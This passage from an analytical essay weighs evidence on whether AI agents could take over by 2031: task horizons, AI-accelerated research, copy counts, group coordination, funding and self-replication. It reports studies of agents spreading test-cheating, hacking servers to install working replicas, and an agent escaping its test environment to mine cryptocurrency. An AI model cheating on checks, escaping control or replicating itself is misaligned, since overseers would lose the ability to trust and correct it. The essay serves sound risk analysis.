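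METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

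### Solved conjectures and failed reports

The same generation of systems has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In October 2026, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991. A few weeks later, a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of its run. So agents can work productively on hard problems for days, at least in mathematics.

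Their ordinary research is much less impressive. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

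Much of the difference comes from how easily the work can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, so an agent can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, and developers can train it on the results of these checks. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Models also evaluate such work poorly. Hong found that they rated their own output above better work by people.

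This matters for any plan that needs every step to succeed. An agent that completes each step 95 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 independent steps in a row. An agent with an 80 per cent success rate per step has about a 1 per cent chance. But if that agent can make three independent attempts at each step, its chance of success per step rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and its chance of completing all 20 rises to about 85 per cent.

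But retrying works only if the agent recognises that it has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. Both conditions hold in mathematics. In a secret plan against people, the agent might not realise that a supplier had become suspicious, and it could not withdraw a message that had alerted the police. Retries also help only with steps the agent can sometimes do. METR found that, among tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only with the last group.

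An agent can therefore perform well on average and still fail at a whole plan because it lacks one skill. It might choose a plan that avoids its weaknesses, or find a person to supply what it lacks, but choosing such a plan would take judgment, which is where current systems are weakest. The evidence from late 2026 strongly suggests that today's agents could not complete a long plan in which mistakes have serious consequences. It is much weaker evidence that they could not do serious damage through a task they can check and repeat.

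### Whether a limited system would stay limited

The question covers systems up to about 2031, and over five years modest differences in the rate of progress lead to very large differences in capability. METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. Starting from 12 hours, five years of doubling every seven months would produce a horizon of about 4,600 hours, or a little over two years of full-time human work. Doubling every four months would produce almost 400,000 hours, or nearly 200 years of work. Neither figure is a forecast, and nobody knows what horizon a catastrophic plan would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon would suffice even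 to automate coding.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations start from horizons that are too long. He compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, an eight-hour benchmark horizon would correspond to about 15 minutes of real research work.

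This is a serious correction to claims about present ability, but it may matter less for 2031. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, it would delay each level of ability by about 20 months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. A few months of data from one company are not enough to establish this. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

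The larger uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, near-future AI may not stay limited for long, because people could use a limited system to build a much stronger one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that this has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with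 other methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which AI already does best, so the rate of progress could double on those tasks without doubling in judgment.

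The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless revised its expectations sharply on the strength of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates:

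| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
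| Run the group's own model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods depend on recent data from the same company, so the agreement between their dates is weaker support than it looks. The group has also made forecasting errors in both directions, which is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, its model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Its 2025 scenario, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75.

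The future pace of AI research depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the speed of research. If each doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next will take 6 months, the one after that 3, and the total will never exceed 24 months. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, each will take 12 months, which is fast but not explosive. If the requirement more than doubles each time, the acceleration will fade.

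*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. But explosive progress and merely fast progress look identical for the first 12 months, and METR's evidence of acceleration covers only about that long.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. But in late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had said AI's help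 in building later models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index. Both could be true if AI's help had offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred, or had become important only recently. OpenAI's account falls between DeepMind's and METR's. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity, and people still set its priorities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

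There is good evidence for some acceleration but only thin evidence for an explosion. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year, so even without an explosion it would be rash to assume that the weaknesses of late 2026 will last until 2031. It is reasonable to expect a human-level system within five years, and nobody can currently rule out a much stronger one. A limited system would not need to escape or deceive anyone to help build its successor, because leading companies are openly trying to use it that way.

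### Capability, adoption and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes could be fatal and organisations demand proof of reliability.

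They also argue that capability is different from power, the ability to change the world. A very capable system that controls no money, machinery or institutions has little power, and people can limit how much it gets. In their view, an organisation would trust a system with important decisions only after it had worked well on less important ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would usually have failed long before then. This argument is strong for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but weaker for one that behaves well in order to gain trust.

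Evidence since they published the essay in April 2025 supports part of their case. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. METR's results on judgment also fit the essay, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

But at least one field, programming, has adopted AI very quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now run up bills of $23,000 a day for them. Programmers can adopt an agent without rebuilding a factory, and they can often test its work immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to restrain AI-assisted AI research, because that research happens inside the companies that adopt AI fastest.

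Slow adoption is a stronger obstacle to a catastrophe in which people hand control to AI than to one in which a system takes what it needs through computers already connected to the internet. If hospitals, power companies and armies need decades to trust AI with important decisions, few will have done so by 2031, however capable the systems are. But slow adoption could even weaken defences against the second kind of catastrophe, since the organisations slowest to rely on AI may also be slow to use it to protect themselves.

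## Many ordinary minds in place of one superior mind

Slow adoption limits how much of the world AI systems run, but not how many copies of a system its developer can start. Once a human-level system exists, the number of working copies depends mainly on the available hardware.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky based his argument on many AI systems with human-like abilities rather than one superior mind. He left aside why AI systems might attack people. He supposed that developers had built systems that could do research and plan much as humans do, and that these systems worked together to overthrow humanity, then asked who would win. He compared them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thought anyone who would worry about those people should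 worry about a similar population in data centres.

### Karnofsky's calculation

The figures come from a forecasting report by Cotra on how much computation a human-level system might need. Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. He then asked how long the developer could run copies with the same amount of computation:

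10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

About 300 million copies could therefore run for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them.

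The result depends entirely on how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. Karnofsky assumed that running a system takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. He assumed that training one takes about ten times the computation forecast in the report to be available in 2036, although this was towards the low end of the report's estimates of what a human-level system might need.

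### The same calculation with current figures

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needs as much computation as he assumes, the same number of operations would run only about 160,000 copies.

But he guessed the computation needed to run such a system from the human brain, and real systems now allow a better guess. Language models read and write in "tokens", which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It also estimates in two ways how many tokens match a day of human work. The first takes people to think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used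 between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

Suppose each copy uses 250 billion operations per token and 2.5 million tokens a day, both near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Suppose also that it does one human workday's worth of work every day of the year, and that chips run models as efficiently as they train them. Each copy then needs about 7 × 10¹² operations per second on average, a fourteenth of Karnofsky's figure. The computation used to train Grok 4 could run about 2.2 million copies for a year, roughly 1/145 of his total. The ends of Epoch AI's ranges give 300,000 to 57 million copies.

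| Assumptions | Training (operations) | Running one copy (operations per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Largest known run, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| Largest known run, GPT-5's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10¹² | 2.2 million |
| Current trend extended to 2030, with a larger model | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | about 100 million |

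The 2.2 million could be too low, because companies may not have disclosed their largest runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one site to have more than double the monthly capacity of the largest data centre at the time by the end of 2026. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a three-month run there could use around five times as much computation as Grok 4. The assumption about efficiency could instead make the figure too high, since Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed when they serve users.

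The last row of the table extrapolates the growth in training computation, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, training computation would reach 10³⁰ in early 2030, six years before Karnofsky's date. Under a common rule of thumb, developers split extra computation evenly between a bigger model and more training data, so a model trained with 2,000 times the computation would need about 45 times as much to run each copy. The result is still about 100 million copies. But the trend would have to last almost five more years, through training runs that would cost far more than any so far.

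Epoch AI also estimated that the hardware OpenAI was using to serve customers in 2025 could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents has since grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate and its models needed no more computing power to run, the estimate would now be about 30 million.

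Karnofsky's number was therefore roughly 100 times too high for a single training run of today's size, but it is not absurd for 2030. These workers are not yet human-level systems, because they match people only on tasks the model can already do.

### Fewer copies that think faster

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar population as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that by about 2027, the computing power used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. He writes that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

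The amount of labour is close to Karnofsky's figure of 300 million. A million instances running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million people, and 3 million at 100 times human speed do as much as 300 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6 per cent of a leading company's computing power. *Counting AGIs*, a collection of such estimates, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. These forecasts share many assumptions about hardware, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

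Karnofsky's AIs have roughly human ability, whereas Amodei's instances surpass the best people in most fields and the copies in *AI 2027* are superintelligent. If these more capable populations could defeat humanity, it would not follow that a population of ordinary ability could. Amodei's essay therefore offers little support for Karnofsky's claim that numbers alone would be enough. It does show that Karnofsky's scenario may not last long, because a company that could run millions of human-level researchers would probably use them to build better AI.

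When each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the last, one fast copy can finish it in a fraction of the time, while adding more copies doesn't speed it up. A smaller group of faster copies also has fewer members to coordinate.

### What extra copies can do

Karnofsky's comparison with the US armed forces overstates the copies' power, because soldiers come with weapons, vehicles and supplies, while a copy has only a connection to other computers. Even research is hard to turn into power, since a design for a new drug or machine has to go through prototypes, trials, factories and regulators before anyone can use or sell it. Karnofsky replies that the copies could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. Amodei adds that people already do a lot on behalf of people they have never met. Both points are fair, but they mean that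 even a large number of copies would need helpers and equipment. Extra copies are most useful for entirely digital work, such as writing software, breaking into networks and AI research.

Where a plan includes physical work, that work soon sets the pace. If a fraction *w* of the plan's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and a system does everything else *s* times faster, the whole plan goes

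1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. With a tenth of the time spent waiting and thinking at 100 times human speed, the plan goes about nine times faster. With half of it spent waiting, the plan goes barely twice as fast. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit his geniuses. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects physical research to advance less than digital research by 2030, though it points out that people will then have strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks. The copies could also reduce *w* themselves, by choosing experiments better or running many at once. They would need laboratories for that, and a million planners who share ten laboratories will mostly be waiting for a turn.

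A million copies of one model may also make the same mistake a million times. The usual formula for combining correlated judgments shows how much this matters. If *n* copies average their judgments and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the group is only as reliable as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten. Developers could reduce the correlation by giving copies different training, tools or information, and Amodei imagines groups of copies with their own specialities. The formula also applies only to judgment. If the work divides into separate pieces, such as searching a million files, a million copies really do get through it a million times as fast. Shared blind spots would therefore do most harm to strategy, which is already where current systems are weakest, and would leave large-scale searches almost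 unaffected.

Much of the hardware is also already in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the newest Nvidia chips, which provide about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could have produced 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 with a large open-weight model, depending on how much text each request contained. For requests typical of agents, the upper limit was 6 billion. If a worker uses 2.5 million tokens per workday, 500 million to 6 billion tokens per second would support between 17 million and about 200 million workers. But demand was already between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grew 3.4-fold. The hardware also stays in use after a training run ends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing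 power in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and its own research. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a single run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months.

This is a good objection to a scenario in which 300 million copies appear the day after training and have no other work to do. It is weaker against Karnofsky's main scenario, in which customers are already paying for the dangerous copies. Those copies would behave well while their numbers grew, and would not need spare hardware until they stopped working for their customers. Diverting even a small share of the copies could matter. One per cent of Epoch AI's figure of 7 million AI workers would be 70,000, while the leading AI companies together have only around 10,000 employees.

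### Whether large groups of agents work together

All of this assumes that the copies act as one group. Karnofsky assumes this coordination and says little about how it would work, beyond suggesting that the systems could email each other. He also relies on coordination to answer people who expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check.

The manager of a trading firm who was given a million new employees would have to decide who does what, in which order, and who checks the results. Among 1,000 workers there are about 500,000 pairs who might need to talk, and among a million there are about 500 billion. Human organisations deal with this through layers of management, which are slow and lose information. AI copies would have some advantages. They can all read the same record at once, and they may predict one another well because they come from the same model.

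Identical copies of an AI system won't necessarily pursue the same goals. They work under different instructions, often for competing customers, and there is now experimental evidence that a copy's surroundings can change its behaviour completely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads between agents. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and no group had more than 256 members.

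Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most of the experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

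Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. In the first round of the team experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated even though the file was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

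To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

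The cheating spread from agent to agent without a conspiracy. Each agent found a way to get its own code accepted, and the agents had no common goal or plan and did not divide the work. Persuasion had no visible effect. When the cheater recommended the trick in the team's chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. To conspire to take over, agents would need to do different jobs towards a distant goal, keep the plan secret, and carry on even when an individual agent would gain nothing from it.

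Some results suggest that a conspiracy would be fragile. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent had posted a warning, and only 2 did after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. The habit of cheating also passed poorly from one agent to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

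Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An earlier experiment that Vaid cites found the reverse, with an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so this is probably not a stable difference between the two developers. Still, in a mixed population, a few agents that reliably report what they see could expose the rest if someone reads the reports.

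The experiments give evidence both for and against Karnofsky's premise. They show that a model that behaves well alone can misbehave almost uniformly in a group, so tests of single agents could miss the danger. But the misbehavior that spread was a shortcut on one task, and it usually faded when the task or the agent changed. A takeover by many ordinary AIs would require an aim that survives millions of such changes, and nobody has yet shown an aim lasting that way in a large group of agents.

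## Getting money, computing power and helpers

Every copy of an AI system runs on chips that somebody else owns and electricity that somebody else pays for. To keep running against its owner's wishes, a system would need hardware it could rely on, money to keep that hardware running, and probably people to do what it could not do through a computer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent economically self-funded when its expected revenue covers its running costs, including computing and storage, so that it no longer needs a human sponsor.

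### Whether a system needs power to gain power

An economic argument suggests that a system could not get started. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models a world in which the strong simply take what they want from the weak. People have strengths *s* from 0 to 1, and a person of strength *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). A new AI begins at the bottom with nothing. It can raise its strength to *s* by spending *c*(*s*), and each further step costs at least as much as the one before. To go beyond strength *y*, it must already have taken enough from everyone weaker:

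∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* > *c*(*y* + d*y*).

An AI can carry out its next step only if it has already taken the resources that step requires. A new AI has taken none, so it can begin only if the first step requires none.

The argument fails if the AI can earn resources instead of seizing them, and Gans mentions trade and persuasion as ways to begin. But an AI that earns enough to begin may still not earn enough to overpower everyone. Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly, and the strength to overpower a fraction *y* of them costs 5 + 150*y*² units. An AI with nothing cannot pay the first 5. If it earns 6, it can begin, and what it takes from people will pay for further steps until it is stronger than about two-thirds of them, but no further. It would have to earn 55 units to overpower everyone.

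Gans's model also rules out alliances, which could help the AI or the people resisting it. It has no law either, so a stronger neighbour would seize the AI's earnings at once. Real courts and banks protect property, including property that an AI secretly controls through a person.

Gans concludes that an AI would decline to create a second AI specialised in gaining power, because it could not control the second one any better than people could control the first. This assumes that a system can improve only by creating separate specialists. Gans concedes that the danger returns if a system can improve itself while keeping its original goals.

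### What one copy costs to run

How much a system would have to earn depends mainly on its hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that two H100s, widely used AI accelerators from Nvidia, rent for $5 to $8 an hour together. Two are enough to run a mid-sized open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes.

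Leading developers do not publish the size of their private models, so any figure for a large one is a guess. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 would be just enough to hold the model, and 16 would leave some memory for running it.

| Model | Accelerators | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
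| Small (27 billion parameters) | 1 A100, an older chip | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |
| Mid-sized (122 billion) | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| Large (assumed 1 trillion) | 16 H100s | $40–64 | $350,000–560,000 |
| Very large (assumed 5 trillion) | 80 H100s | $200–320 | $1.8–2.8 million |

A freelancer who charges $40 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year earns $80,000. One installation of the large model would therefore have to earn as much as five to seven such freelancers.

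But an installation can do many jobs at once. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and chips that serve users reach perhaps 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. If an AI worker needs 7 × 10¹² operations per second, the middle estimate for GPT-5, then 16 H100s could support between 100 and 650 workers at $500 to $5,000 a year each. Even with only 100 workers, about seven would need to earn a freelancer's income to cover the installation's cost.

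### Earning the money

The best model matched or beat freelancers on 41 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so ability to do the work is no longer the main obstacle. But that test supplied the projects, whereas a self-employed agent would also have to find clients, win their trust, settle disputes and receive payment.

The agent would also face competition. If customers can rent an equally good model from its developer for a few dollars, they have little reason to pay an unknown agent $40 an hour. Competition would push the price of such work down towards the cost of the computing. An agent might survive on that income but would struggle to build up much money, so the $80,000 figure is probably too high if many similar systems are available.

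Theft would avoid this problem. Anthropic tested its models on 405 "smart contracts", programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, all of which attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, exploited every weakness in the test. The thefts were simulated, and every contract was already known to have a weakness. The owners of today's contracts can also use such models to look for flaws before attackers do. Still, theft is a more direct route to a large sum than freelancing.

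In at least one small case, an agent has raised money on its own initiative. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

Many AI agents will be able to handle money without breaking any rules. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Earlier tools mostly let agents read and analyse data, but a growing share of new ones let them make trades and transfer assets.

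### Copying itself onto other machines

According to Air and colleagues, METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test the separate skills such an agent would need. Its tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

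The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The AI Security Institute warned that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

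*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The rating was based on two studies with conflicting results. In one, a model copied itself when researchers gave it access to the target machine. In the other, the original RepliBench study, models fell short on some of the necessary skills. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only studies found by August 2025.

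Air and colleagues have since tested the whole sequence. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and the software that ran it, and start a working replica. Leaving out attempts in which the model refused, the success rates were:

| Model | Release | Working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
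| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the mid-sized open-weight model instead of copying themselves. Their scores therefore do not measure whether they could steal their own weights from their developers. But a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy its own weights in 33 per cent of attempts, using a single accelerator.

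Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every attempt, but they usually failed to get a replica running. Opus 4.6 improved most at this installation step, which was also a weak point in RepliBench.

In another demonstration, run only once, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each replica attacked the next machine without human help, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In repeated laboratory trials with the mid-sized model, where each copy had to exploit a different weakness, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third.

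A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one successor, on average, before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy must attack more than three suitable targets, and at 6 per cent, about 17. Suitable targets are scarce, because a server needs powerful accelerators as well as an exploitable flaw. The researchers think that finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck in practice. In their tests, they planted one easy flaw in each server, left out the defences that real companies use, and told the agent where the first target was.

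This limits large models most. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate itself this way because it needs so much hardware. The estimate above supports this, since far fewer machines can run a copy that needs 16 linked H100s than one that needs a single A100.

An AI system running on stolen hardware, however, would not need income. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between computers) that runs open-weight models on the machines it has compromised, so its victims pay for the computing. Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the specific flaws it uses, but this one devises a new attack for each target.

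### Skill at breaking into computers

Whether real defences would stop such an agent depends on how good AI systems are at breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mainly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. On this index, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

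The evidence on *finding* flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws disclosed at 21 major organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Thorough checking may therefore leave an attacker with little to find, though most software gets much less attention than curl.

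AI models have kept getting better at hacking. In late 2025, models struggled with the second and third stages of a nine-stage attack on a simulated network. By May 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. The same model helped break into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

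An agent with these skills could very probably take over some poorly protected servers. Taking over many powerful servers and keeping control of them would be much harder, and no public test has shown an agent doing so against active defenders.

### When the model is already public

An AI system with private weights must copy them off its developer's servers before it can run anywhere else, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In some of the experiments by Air and colleagues, agents on their own downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine.

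Better security at the leading companies therefore cannot block this route. Safety training cannot either, because people can remove it by training the model further. In 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. If the gap stays that size, security at a leading company delays public access to a dangerous ability by less than a year.

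That delay is still useful, because defenders can meanwhile use the stronger private models to find and fix flaws. An open-weight agent's abilities would also be available to police, companies and rival criminals, who could all run the same model, often on much better hardware.

A private system could try to use public models instead of escaping. It might send instructions to open-weight agents elsewhere, or train them to behave as it does. But those agents would be different systems, and the first system's goals would have to carry over to them. Publishing a model's weights makes it easy for some capable agent to run outside anyone's control, but does much less to help a particular system preserve its own aims.

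### Recruiting people

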